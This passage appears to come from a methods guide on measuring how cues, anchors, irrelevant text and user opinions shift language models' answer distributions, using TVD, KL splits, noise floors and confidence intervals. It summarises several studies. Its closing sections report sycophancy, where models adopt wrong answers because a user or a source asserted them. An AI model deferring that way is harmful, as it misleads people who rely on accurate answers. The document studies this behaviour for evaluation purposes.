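For a cue that names an option, the log odds of that option against the rest may be nearly the only measure a researcher needs. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested this with hints from various sources. It took each unhinted distribution, raised the named option to its hinted probability, and shrank the others in proportion. In Example 1 this would give 0.08, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.30. The actual probabilities with the cue are 0.08, 0.50, 0.12 and 0.30, so the adjustment explains about 63% of the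 TVD. In the experiments it explained 92.6 to 96.7 percent, depending on the model. These percentages are slightly too high because the study fitted and tested the adjustment on the same answers. They still suggest that hints mostly raise the probability of the named option and leave the others in roughly their old proportions. A researcher should also report TVD to reveal exceptions such as Example 1.

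The rule for handling zero probabilities should be fixed in advance. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* adds half an answer to each option's count before computing the KL divergence, so with four options, one that never appears in 100 samples gets a probability of 0.5/102, or about 0.005. When a service returns only the most likely tokens, Chauvin and colleagues give a missing token the lowest log-probability in that response. Either rule can determine most of the log-odds shift for an option that starts near zero, so it's worth checking whether the conclusion holds under a different rule.

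None of these measures accounts for the order of the options. If 0.20 of the probability moves from "agree" to "strongly disagree", TVD is the same as if it had moved to "strongly agree". For rating scales, *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the probability moved by the number of steps it travels. On a five-point scale, the distance is 0.60 for the first move and 0.20 for the second. If the options are numbers, the change in their probability-weighted average (the expected value) also shows the direction of the shift.

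### An experiment with irrelevant numbers

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just seen. In the classic experiment, people who saw a roulette wheel stop at 10 gave a median estimate of 25 percent for the share of African countries in the United Nations, and people who saw it stop at 65 gave 45 percent. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) tested whether irrelevant numbers have a similar effect on language models.

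The researchers took 100 questions with numerical answers and gave each one nine options: the correct number, a low anchor, a high anchor and values in between. For one question, the correct answer was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49. Each prompt began with an irrelevant sentence that mentioned a slot machine and one of the anchors. In the control prompt, a string of Xs of the same token length replaced the anchor. The researchers read the logits of the nine option letters and applied the softmax to those letters alone. To reduce letter and position effects, they averaged each number's probability over 20 random option orders.

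They then subtracted the expected value under the control from the expected value under the anchor, and divided by the range of the options. For the question about days, the range is 34 days, so a shift of −0.112 would lower the expected answer by 3.8 days. They also measured the logit difference between the correct option and the anchor option, averaged over four rotations. The table reverses the sign of this difference to give the rise in the log odds of the anchor option against the correct one. Each cell lists the result for low anchors first, then high anchors.

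| Model | Shift in expected value | Rise in log odds of anchor against correct | TVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | −0.112 / +0.134 | 1.28 / 2.29 | 0.20 / 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | −0.141 / +0.202 | 3.69 / 7.10 | 0.37 / 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −0.035 / +0.042 | 0.12 / 0.31 | 0.06 / 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | −0.063 / +0.023 | 0.78 / 1.41 | 0.15 / 0.16 |

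On average, every model moved toward the anchor. The shift was less consistent across individual questions, and the instruction-tuned Llama moved toward the high anchor on only 65 of the 100 questions.

In the Qwen rows, the shift in log odds was about three times as large after instruction tuning (2.9 times for low anchors and 3.1 for high), but the shift in expected value was only 1.3 and 1.5 times as large. The log odds alone could therefore wrongly suggest that tuning made the model three times as easy to sway. For Llama with high anchors, the two shifts changed in opposite directions after tuning. The log-odds shift grew 4.5 times, while the shift in expected value fell by almost half.

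Contextual entrainment could account for part of the rise in the anchor option, because the test prompt contains a number that is also one of the options, while the control prompt has Xs in its place. A control that mentions the same number in another role would help separate this effect from anchoring. The results also depend on the number of options. When Owusu and colleagues offered only two, a high anchor lowered the instruction-tuned Qwen's expected value by 0.421 instead of raising it. The expected pattern became reasonably stable at five to seven options.

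### Why sharper distributions give larger log-odds shifts

Suppose instruction tuning did nothing except multiply every logit by a constant k. If k is above 1, the distribution becomes sharper, with more probability on the leading option. The log odds between options i and j are the difference between their logits, z(i) − z(j). After tuning, they are k times as large, both with the cue (z′) and without it. The change that the cue produces is therefore

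k[z′(i) − z′(j)] − k[z(i) − z(j)] = k × {[z′(i) − z′(j)] − [z(i) − z(j)]}

which is k times the original change. This is temperature scaling in reverse, with k = 1/T. The table applies k = 3 to Example 1.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue, original | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| User suggests D, original | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| No cue, sharpened | 0.005 | 0.904 | 0.085 | 0.005 |
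| User suggests D, sharpened | 0.003 | 0.810 | 0.011 | 0.175 |

The log odds of D against B now rise by 3.58 instead of 1.19, exactly three times as much. The log odds of D against all the other options together rise by 3.66 instead of 1.35, or 2.7 times as much, because the rule is exact only between two single options. TVD falls slightly, from 0.20 to 0.17. Anyone who compared log odds would report that the cue's influence had tripled, even though the cue is no more effective than before and the answer is still B.

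Sharpening can raise or lower TVD, so TVD is not a safe substitute. If two options are equally likely, a push of 0.5 in log-odds moves one of them from 0.50 to 0.62. After sharpening by a factor of 3, the push becomes 1.5 and moves that option from 0.50 to 0.82. If the model instead starts with 0.90 on one option, a push of 0.5 against that option lowers it to 0.85. After the same sharpening, the option starts at 0.999 and falls to 0.994. Shifts in expected value have the same problem.

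Instruction tuning sharpens distributions, as the earlier comparisons with base models showed, but it does more than multiply the logits by a constant. That alone, like temperature scaling, could not change how often a cue flips the answer, yet Yao and colleagues found fewer flips after tuning when the remark came before the question. Sharpening could explain much of Qwen's threefold increase, but the published averages are not enough to tell how much.

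One remedy is to put the models on a common scale before comparing them. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) divided the logits of Gemma 3 12B by 3.3, the temperature that gave the best calibration on a set of two-option questions, and used the rescaled logits in all its later experiments. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) chooses the temperature that best matches a tuned model's confidence to its base model's, so it needs no questions with known answers. Both methods assume that a single number describes the difference in sharpness.

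A simpler check is to divide the push by the original gap. The remark in Example 1 removed 70% of B's lead over D, and it still removes 70% after sharpening. This ratio is unstable when the two options start almost level, so a study should use the median over questions or divide the average push by the average gap. Log-odds shifts still work well for comparing cues within one model, but comparisons between models should also report the ratio or the flip rate.

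### The noise floor

The noise floor is the size of shift that appears when nothing relevant has changed. Even an identical prompt can give slightly different probabilities each time. Graphics processors round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations, which depends on which other prompts are being processed. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times on four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The logits varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability. The probabilities varied noticeably when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9, but very little when they were near 0 or 1.

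The difference comes from the softmax, under which a small change δ in an option's log odds against the rest changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.1, the probability changes by about 0.025 when p is 0.5 but only 0.001 when p is 0.99. A threshold such as "ignore shifts below 0.01" would therefore be too lax for some questions and too strict for others, while the same threshold in log odds can be used for all. The variation grew when the processor handled more prompts at once, so researchers should measure it by repeating some unchanged prompts on the system they will use.

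Estimating probabilities by counting answers adds sampling error, which is especially a problem for measures that are never negative. If a model has the first distribution in Example 1 and a researcher draws two sets of 100 answers from the same prompt, the TVD between the sets will average about 0.09. Averaging over more questions doesn't reduce this figure, because no question can contribute a negative amount to offset the others. Signed changes, such as changes in log odds, largely cancel across questions when there is no effect.

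Irrelevant text moves the distribution too. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words such as "grfogdm" before questions from four tests. They sampled 20 answers to each question without the text and 20 with it, two for each of ten different texts. All the models ran with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. The researchers defined instability as the absolute change in the share of correct answers to each question, averaged over questions. The table gives the instability of four of their eight models on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, in percentage points.

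| Model | Change in average accuracy | Instability, observed | Noise floor | Instability, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.0 | 13.9 | 2.6 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +8.5 | 16.4 | 2.8 | 13.6 |

In most cases average accuracy hardly changed, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. The case with the highest corrected instability, 13.6 points, is an exception, because Gemini's average accuracy also rose by 8.5 points. Mistral Large 3 is a better example of gains and losses offsetting each other.

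The correction is necessary because 20 answers give only a rough estimate. If a model is right half the time on a question, two sets of 20 answers to the same prompt will differ by about 12.5 points on average. Zhang and colleagues estimated the noise floor with a bootstrap, a method that draws new samples from existing data:

1. For each question, take only the 20 answers given without the irrelevant text.
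2. Draw from them at random, with replacement, to make a pretend baseline and ten pretend sets of answers "with" the text.
3. Compute the instability between the pretend conditions. It reflects sampling error alone, as all the answers came from one prompt.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times, average the results, and subtract the average from the observed instability.

For gpt-oss-120b, about four-fifths of the apparent instability was sampling error. But subtraction can remove too much. When the true shift on a question is large, sampling error is as likely to shrink the observed change as to enlarge it, so little should be subtracted. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is biased. They also split the answers into two halves, using one to find the 10 percent of questions where accuracy fell most and the other to measure the drop. For Mistral Large 3 on GPQA, the estimated drop on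 those questions was 61.7 points with this method and 53.2 with subtraction. Independent halves also solve the problem of absolute values, because the product of the two halves' shifts, averaged over many splits, estimates the square of the true shift and averages zero when there is no shift.

A study of cues should include irrelevant sentences among its controls. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 showed some instability on another test, MMLU-Pro, after only ten tokens of made-up words, about the length of a user's remark. Researchers also can't rely on a list of fragile questions from a study of other models, because the changes on MMLU-Pro had an average correlation of 0.00 between models. Li, Wang and colleagues edited prompts and found shifts even when the answer stayed the same. The average shift ranged from 2.9 to 9.0 percentage points in typed-decision models, and from 6.1 to 15.8 in the ordinary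 models they came from. Incorrect judgments and conflicting descriptions produced the largest shifts, but irrelevant information and changes in presentation also produced some. A cue has a specific effect only to the extent that its shift exceeds the shifts from irrelevant information and changes in presentation.

### Intervals and tests over questions

The natural unit of analysis is the question. For each one, the researcher computes the change d between the control and the cued prompt, and then the mean change and its 95% confidence interval:

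mean(d) ± 1.96 × s / √N

where s is the standard deviation of the changes and N is the number of questions. Suppose the mean change in log odds over 200 questions is 0.40 and s is 1.5. The interval runs from 0.19 to 0.61, which excludes zero. Now suppose the log odds themselves have a standard deviation of 3 between questions, and the researcher treats the two conditions as unrelated groups. The interval becomes −0.19 to 0.99, and the effect appears to be indistinguishable from chance. Pairing helps because it removes the differences between questions. As *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains, it reduces the variance whenever the two sets of scores are correlated, and scores from one model on the same question nearly always are.

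With sampled answers, s also includes the randomness of each answer. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this randomness from the variation between questions and finds that the randomness is usually larger. Drawing more answers per question, or reading the label probabilities directly, can therefore narrow the interval considerably without new questions.

Several readings of one question don't count as several questions. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, scored 101 possible answers, from 0% to 100%, after a low and a high anchor, and ran a paired test across the 101 differences for each prompt. The paper warns that these differences come from the same model evaluations and are not independent observations. A small p-value from this test applies to one prompt and doesn't show that the effect would recur with another. Readings of one question under different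 option orders, paraphrases or versions of a cue that name different options aren't independent either, so the researcher should average them within each question before testing across questions. The researcher can also compute a confidence interval with the bootstrap, by drawing whole questions at random with replacement, keeping all the readings that belong to each, and recomputing the result. Zhang and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times for each of their intervals.

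Sometimes the aim is to find out which individual questions the cue affected. Testing 400 questions at the 5% level would produce about 20 false alarms even if the cue did nothing. The Asch conformity study had 396 questions and applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. It also ran a permutation test, shuffling the labels "alone" and "group" 20,000 times to see how often chance produced a difference as large as the real one.

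If the interval includes zero, the study should state how large an effect it could have missed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) requires this of tests of whether further training has changed a model's behavior, and adds two checks that work equally well for prompts. A null test compares two samples from the same model, and the result should be zero. A known dose is a change of known strength, which shows whether the method can detect a real effect. In a study of cues, the dose could be a sentence that almost always moves the answer, such as a false statement that the answer key gives D. Dividing a cue's shift by the shift from this sentence would also make results easier to compare between models, because uniform sharpening affects both shifts equally.

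### What a significant shift establishes about cause

The researcher decides which prompt the model receives, so the difference between the two prompts is the clear cause of a shift beyond the noise floor. This is stronger evidence than a correlation in records of real conversations, where users who suggest an answer may also ask different questions.

A shift in the distribution doesn't show which difference between the prompts caused it. In the anchoring study, the anchored prompt had a number where the control had Xs, so the cause could be the size of the number, its reappearance among the options, or the presence of any number at all. Each additional control prompt can rule out one of these explanations. The shift also doesn't show how the influence works inside the model. Owusu and colleagues investigated that separately by running the control prompt while replacing part of the model's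 internal activity with activity from the anchored prompt.

Significance doesn't measure importance either. With 10,000 questions and a standard deviation of 1.5, a mean change of 0.03 in log odds would just reach significance, although it raises a probability of 0.50 by less than one percentage point. An influence can also be strong when the mean change is close to zero, because it may raise the log odds sharply on some questions and lower them sharply on others, as the made-up words did.

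## Telling apart changes between wrong answers

Neither accuracy nor the probability of the correct option changes in Example 2, because D gains probability only from the other wrong options. TVD measures the size of the shift but not its direction. To find such a shift, a researcher has to separate probability that moves between the correct and wrong options from probability that moves among the wrong options, then check which wrong option gained.

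### Splitting the shift

For TVD, the absolute change in the correct option's probability measures how much probability moved between right and wrong answers. The remainder moved among the wrong options. In Example 1, where B is correct, the TVD is 0.20 because D gains 0.20, with 0.05 coming from B and 0.15 from A and C.

The KL divergence also splits exactly. Let c be the correct option, w = 1 − p(c) the total probability of the wrong options, and q(i) = p(i)/w the share of that total on wrong option i. A prime marks the same quantities with the cue. Since p(i) = w × q(i) for every wrong option,

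ln[p(i) / p′(i)] = ln(w / w′) + ln[q(i) / q′(i)]

Multiplying by p(i), summing over the wrong options and adding the term for the correct option gives

KL(p ‖ p′) = {p(c) ln[p(c) / p′(c)] + w ln(w / w′)} + w × KL(q ‖ q′)

The part in braces is the divergence between the two distributions' totals for right and wrong answers. The last term is the probability of being wrong times the divergence within the wrong options. This decomposition is a case of the chain rule for KL divergence. Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2022) derived it for image classifiers in *Decoupled Knowledge Distillation*.

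In Example 1, the part in braces is 0.55 ln(0.55/0.50) + 0.45 ln(0.45/0.50), which equals 0.005 nats. The shares of A, C and D among the wrong options go from 0.22, 0.56 and 0.22 to 0.16, 0.24 and 0.60, which is a divergence of 0.319. Multiplying this by 0.45 gives 0.143.

| | Total | Between right and wrong | Among the wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, TVD | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 (75%) |
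| Example 1, KL from no cue to cue | 0.148 | 0.005 | 0.143 (97%) |
| Example 2, TVD | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 (100%) |
| Example 2, KL from no cue to cue | 0.197 | 0 | 0.197 (100%) |

The percentages for Example 1 differ because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so B's small loss adds very little to it. TVD is the better guide to how much behavior changes. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models with the originals. The share of positions where the most probable token changed was close to the TVD, with a median ratio of 1.05. Estimating that share from KL divergence required a conversion factor that varied fourfold between models and texts. These were tokens in running text, but the same reasoning should apply to answers to multiple-choice questions.

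KL divergence detects one kind of movement that the TVD split misses. Suppose a cue moves 0.05 of probability from B to D and leaves A and C unchanged. The TVD split counts all of this as movement between right and wrong. But D's share of the wrong probability has risen from 0.22 to 0.30, so the KL split also shows a change within the wrong options. The within-wrong part of the KL split is zero only if every wrong option's probability changes by the same factor.

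The weight w can make a large change look small. If a model gives the correct option 0.99, the divergence within the wrong options counts for only a hundredth of its size, so it's worth also reporting KL(q ‖ q′) without the weight. The shares among wrong options carry information. Zhao, Cui and colleagues trained a small image classifier to imitate a larger one. The small classifier reached 72.5 percent accuracy without imitation, 73.6 percent with the full KL divergence, 74.3 percent when it imitated only the shares among the wrong classes, and 68.6 percent when it imitated only the right and wrong totals.

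Rounding errors can make the calculation wrong when the two distributions are almost the same. KL divergence cannot be negative, but *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) found that a standard function in that software library returned negative values for 30.2 percent of tokens when comparing a model with a nearly identical compressed copy. A researcher should compute both parts from high-precision log-probabilities and treat a negative result as an error.

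### Four kinds of answer change

When a study has only the written answers, each question falls into one of four groups: right to wrong, wrong to right, wrong to another wrong answer, or no change. The change in accuracy is the wrong-to-right rate minus the right-to-wrong rate. The two rates can cancel out, and changes between wrong answers don't affect the result.

Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, counted such changes in 41 model versions. They used 60 reasoning questions, 50 of them with objective answers, on subjects such as dates and the order of events. Each model answered every question in its original form, with the option labels shifted by one place, with the options reordered, and again in its original form. The researchers compared the content of the chosen options, so a new letter for the same date did not count as a change.

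GPT-4o scored 39 out of 50 on the objective questions both before and after relabeling, but 11 of its answers changed: five from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one between two wrong answers. Repeating the original prompt changed four answers, so relabeling probably did not cause all 11 changes. Satla and Nagaraj chose this case afterwards to illustrate the problem, and it is not typical of all the models.

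The totals for ten versions run at temperature 0 are more informative. The wrong-to-wrong figures below come from subtracting the other two kinds of change from the total.

| Change from the original prompt | Relabeled (498 comparisons) | Reordered (500 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 26 (5.2%) | 33 (6.6%) |
| Wrong to right | 31 (6.2%) | 48 (9.6%) |
| Wrong to another wrong answer | 38 (7.6%) | 32 (6.4%) |
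| No change | 403 (80.9%) | 387 (77.4%) |
| Any change when the prompt was repeated | 26 (5.2%) | 26 (5.2%) |

Relabeling changed 19% of the answers but raised accuracy by only one percentage point. Changes from one wrong answer to another were the most common kind, at 40% of all changes. Counting only gains and losses in correctness would have found 57 changes instead of 95. The repeated prompts also need sorting into the four groups, because wrong-to-wrong changes may have a different noise floor from the others.

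The right-to-wrong rate measures harm, the wrong-to-right rate measures benefit, and the wrong-to-wrong rate measures influence that doesn't affect accuracy. Together, they show how unstable the answers are. The rates also depend on the denominator. Satla and Nagaraj divide by all the questions, which gives GPT-4o a right-to-wrong rate of 10% and a wrong-to-wrong rate of 2%. But relabeling changed 5 of the 39 answers that were originally right (13%) and 6 of the 11 that were originally wrong (55%).

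Wrong answers are generally less stable than right ones because models give them a smaller lead in probability over the alternatives. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with compressed copies of themselves. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the gap in probability between the top two options averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One form of compression changed 5.0 percent of the right answers and 13.2 percent of the wrong ones. The paper's main measure left out changes from one wrong answer to another, partly because users may care less about them. Including them would have raised the number of changes on MMLU by 43 percent. Leaving them out may be reasonable for judging a compressed model, but in a study of influence it discards some of the answers that are easiest to change.

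### What the destination suggests

If the probability moves to the option a cue names, the cue is the obvious explanation, but the model may also favor that option's letter, or the option may be a plausible wrong answer. Changing the cue or the order of the options can help distinguish these explanations.

| Explanation | The cue names D | The same cue names A | The options are reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
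| The cue pulls toward the option it names | D gains | A gains | The named option gains at any letter |
| Uncertainty brings out a preference for the letter D | D gains | D gains | Whichever option is now at D gains |
| Uncertainty brings out a common mistake | D gains | D gains | The same text gains at any letter |
| The prompt causes general confusion | The options become more equal | The options become more equal | The options become more equal |

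Satla and Nagaraj show how reordering separates a preference for a label from a preference for a position. They asked models to choose among four meaningless labels, ZK, MP, RV and QT, and varied the order. One version of Cohere's Command model chose RV in 47 of 48 usable replies, wherever it appeared in the list. Grok 3 chose the first label listed in all 50 replies. Very weak models may rely on such habits even on real questions. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning about proverbs, found that the tiny Gemma 3 270M chose D 89.6 percent of the time.

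*Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) gives a clear example of probability moving toward a cued answer. On one MMLU question, GPT-4.1 nano gave the correct answer, B, a probability of 63.7 percent, C 20.7 percent and D 14.2 percent. When a student asked whether the answer was C, C rose to 98.9 percent. When the student was instead choosing between A and D, D rose to 99.9 percent. A preference for one letter could not produce both results. The student's remark didn't fully determine the probabilities either, since A received almost nothing even when the student mentioned it.

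Across all questions and the four kinds of remark, GPT-4.1 nano changed its answer to an option the student mentioned in 18.8% of cases and to another option in 2.8%, so 87% of its changes went to a mentioned option. For GPT-4o the figures were 4.4% and 2.6%, or 63% of changes. The GPT-4o result is weaker evidence because some remarks mentioned two options, and a random change could then land on one of them up to two-thirds of the time.

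### Comparing cues for different options

The direct test uses the design recommended earlier, in which the same cue names each option in turn. The table extends Example 1 with invented figures.

| | A | B (correct) | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| User suggests A | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| User suggests B | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| User suggests C | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
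| User suggests D | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Each option has its highest probability when the user suggests it, as the cue explanation predicts. D has a probability of 0.30 when the user suggests D and an average of 0.075 when the user suggests A or C, the other wrong options. The average excludes the row for B, the correct answer, because a hint toward B lowers the probability of every wrong option. A hint toward A or C also takes some probability from D, so this comparison shows which option the cue favors, but the control prompt is a better baseline for measuring the size of the effect.

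The row for B is also useful because a model that adopts correct and incorrect suggestions equally often is probably responding more to the presence of a suggestion than to its content. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026), three Qwen3 models that had first declined to answer then adopted correct and incorrect suggestions at similar rates, about 45 to 50 percent.

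Comparing cues that do and don't name an answer can separate a model's doubt about its own answer from a shift toward the named one. In *Are You Sure You're Sure? Two Confounds in a Sycophancy Benchmark*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) had a user object to a model's answer, with or without proposing another. In multiple-choice tests, naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's answer by 14.1 percentage points for Qwen3 4B and 48.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. The objection alone could unsettle the model's answer, but much of the shift toward a particular alternative depended on the user naming it.

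Researchers comparing different cues should use the same named option in each. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) chose one wrong option for each question and attributed it to various sources. Among questions that the models had answered correctly without a cue, "A subject expert chose option X" moved 41.1 percent of the answers to X, and "Most people who saw this question chose option X" moved 12.5 percent. Because X was the same option in both prompts, its own appeal cannot explain the difference.

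The smaller effects are harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to X in 1.3 percent of cases when the prompt attributed X to another AI assistant. Some of those switches might have happened anyway, and Ravikiran and Vohra did not report how often an irrelevant sentence moved answers to X. Their measure also counts only switches away from right answers, so it would leave out Example 2.

When a prompt contains two influences, they should point to different options. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) uses questions where the correct answer, the user's answer and the answer supported by an inserted passage are all different. If the user and the passage both supported D and the model switched to D, we could not tell which one it had followed.

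### What confusion looks like

A cue may only make the model less sure of the right answer. The lost probability is then unlikely to spread evenly over the wrong options, because they are rarely equally attractive. In *FinExam-10K* (2026), a test based on professional finance exams, the most popular wrong option on a hard question attracted a median of 92.3 percent of the models' wrong answers. If all the wrong options had been equally likely, the figure would have been 60.5 percent, which is well above a half or a third because a handful of answers will bunch together by chance. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) similarly found that two models' wrong answers coincided up to 3.2 times as often as they would if spread evenly.

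A better baseline for a simple loss of confidence keeps the wrong options in their original proportions. In Example 1, B's loss of 0.05 would then raise A and D from 0.10 to 0.11 and C from 0.25 to 0.28. D actually rose to 0.30 and C fell to 0.12, so a loss of confidence in B cannot explain the shift. General confusion would also make the proportions more equal, so C would rise less than in this baseline or even fall. But it would not put D so far ahead of A, because the two started equal.

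*Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) applies entropy, a measure of evenness, to students' wrong answers alone. In Example 1, D replaces C as the leading wrong option, but the entropy of the three wrong options barely changes, from 1.00 to 0.94 nats (an even split would give 1.10). Entropy can help identify confusion, but it doesn't show which options gained or lost probability.

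### Small probabilities and doubtful answer keys

If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.999, the wrong options share 0.001, and rounding can determine how they appear to split it. Felicio notes that a common number format, bf16, stores logits in steps of 0.0625 to 0.25. One step of 0.25 would change two equally likely wrong options from 50% each to 56% and 44% of their combined probability. A study could restrict the analysis of changes between wrong answers to questions where the wrong options have a combined probability of at least 0.05 without the cue. It should set that threshold in advance and choose the questions without using the cued distribution.

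Strong models also give too few wrong answers on easy questions to measure precisely how often those answers change. A model that is right on 97% of 500 questions has 15 wrong answers. If two of them change to other wrong answers, the rate is 13%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 40%. Thirteen of the versions that Satla and Nagaraj tested made only two changes in 644 comparisons after relabeling, one from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. Harder questions provide more changes to study. On Ravikiran and Vohra's English questions, models switched from the right answer to the named option in 6.6% of cases when the other three models had all been right without a cue, and in 27.8% when none had.

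The split also depends on the answer key. Arvin cites an estimate that about 6.5% of MMLU's keys are wrong, which could account for most of the apparent errors of a model that scores 90%. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found a question in MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options, whose key gave 198.7 meters although the correct answer was 209.1. A model that switched from 209.1 to 220.5 would appear to have changed from one wrong answer to another, although its first answer was right. Satla and Nagaraj corrected two of their own keys before collecting answers.

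Some wrong options are nearly right or defensible. The same audit found such answers among the extra options that a language model wrote for MMLU-Pro. *Rethinking Decoupled Knowledge Distillation* (2025) shows that the KL split works for any two groups of options, so it can handle these cases by separating acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. Each group contributes its own internal divergence, weighted by its total probability. If C in Example 1 were also acceptable, the total probability of the acceptable options would fall from 0.80 to 0.62. The part of the divergence between the two groups would be 0.076 nats, about half of the whole shift, compared with 3% when only B counts as right.

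## Influences found this way: user opinions, dialect, outside verdicts and training data

Most models' answers shift when the user states an opinion. Some of that shift may be reasonable, since people who offer an opinion often have grounds for it. Comparing the answers with and without the opinion measures the total shift, but it can't separate a sensible response to evidence from deference to the user. Researchers have tried to separate the two by changing who holds the opinion.

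### User opinions: deference or evidence?

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for the probability of an outcome, using three versions of each prompt. The first gave evidence but no opinion. The second added that a named person believed in the outcome, and the third replaced the name with "I". The three tasks were to forecast how a conversation would end, judge whether an action was moral, and judge whether an action would be acceptable in a given country.

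The change from the first prompt to the second shows how much weight a model gives to a stranger's opinion, and the change from the second to the third shows how much more it gives to the user's. Atwell and colleagues measured both changes in log odds of the outcome. They calculated these from percentages that the models wrote out, not from token probabilities, so the figures describe what a user would read.

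| Model | No opinion to user's opinion | No opinion to stranger's opinion | Stranger's opinion to user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.161 | −0.042 | 1.163 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.551 | −0.079 | 0.624 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.641 | 0.264 | 0.351 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.294 | 0.183 | 0.201 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.398 | 0.323 | 0.075 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.152 | 0.083 | 0.069 |

The user's opinion affected every model significantly more than a stranger's did, but the size of the gap varied greatly. For GPT-4o mini, a stranger's opinion would move a probability of 0.50 to 0.58, and the user's would move it to 0.60. The two small Llama models shifted toward the user's opinion but not toward the stranger's. Comparing probabilities only with and without the user's opinion would have shown a similar total effect for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, and missed how much they differed in the extra weight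 given to the user.

The second and third columns should add up to the first if all three cover the same questions. For Phi-4 they add up to 0.384 instead of 0.294, so some questions must be missing from some of the averages. These may be questions where the stated probability was 0 or 100 percent, which has no log odds.

The design assumes that a user's opinion deserves the same weight as a stranger's. But a user who asks how a negotiation will end may have taken part in it, and their opinion would then deserve more weight. The stranger's opinion is also an imperfect baseline. As Atwell and colleagues point out, a prompt that quotes only one side may suggest that the user agrees with it, so the second column may already include some deference to the user.

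BASIL's other measure asks whether the opinion makes a model less consistent with its own judgments. Suppose a model puts the chance of an outcome at 0.40, and says that the evidence would turn up in 60% of cases where the outcome occurs and 30% of cases where it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability after seeing the evidence should be

(0.60 × 0.40) / (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 0.57

If the model states a probability of 0.65, then 0.75 once the user agrees, its error grows from 0.08 to 0.18. If it instead moves from 0.45 to 0.55, its error shrinks from 0.12 to 0.02. Atwell and colleagues report that deference increased a model's error when its probability was already too high. This result was certain because they selected only cases where the probability then rose further. Across all cases, the error increased significantly only for the two Llama models. The calculation also doesn't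 treat the user's opinion as evidence, so even a justified response to it can count as an error.

### The case for sycophancy as updating

Researchers call a model's excessive agreement with its user *sycophancy*, and many attribute it to training that rewards approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that it is mostly a by-product of models' useful tendency to revise their answers when the prompt contains new information. On this view, the fault is that models give unsupported claims too much weight, whoever makes them.

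The study tested two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) and two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5), giving each model MMLU-Pro questions it had already answered correctly. An added sentence attributed a wrong answer to the user, an acquaintance, an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when it came from the user than from an acquaintance, which agrees with BASIL. But they adopted it far more often when it came from a source that sounded credible. They also adopted it more often as a source's stated accuracy rose from 20 to 50 to 90 percent. When the user and a credible source gave different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's more often than the user's.

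Shapira and colleagues then told the models that only an independent grader, never the user, would see the answer. The user's false claim moved answers by about as much as before. The models were able to take the audience into account, because they did so correctly in a separate task where the best choice depended on who received the reply. This is good evidence against sycophancy as a calculated attempt to please the reader. It is weaker evidence against a habit created by approval-based training, because such a habit might persist even when the user can't see the answer.

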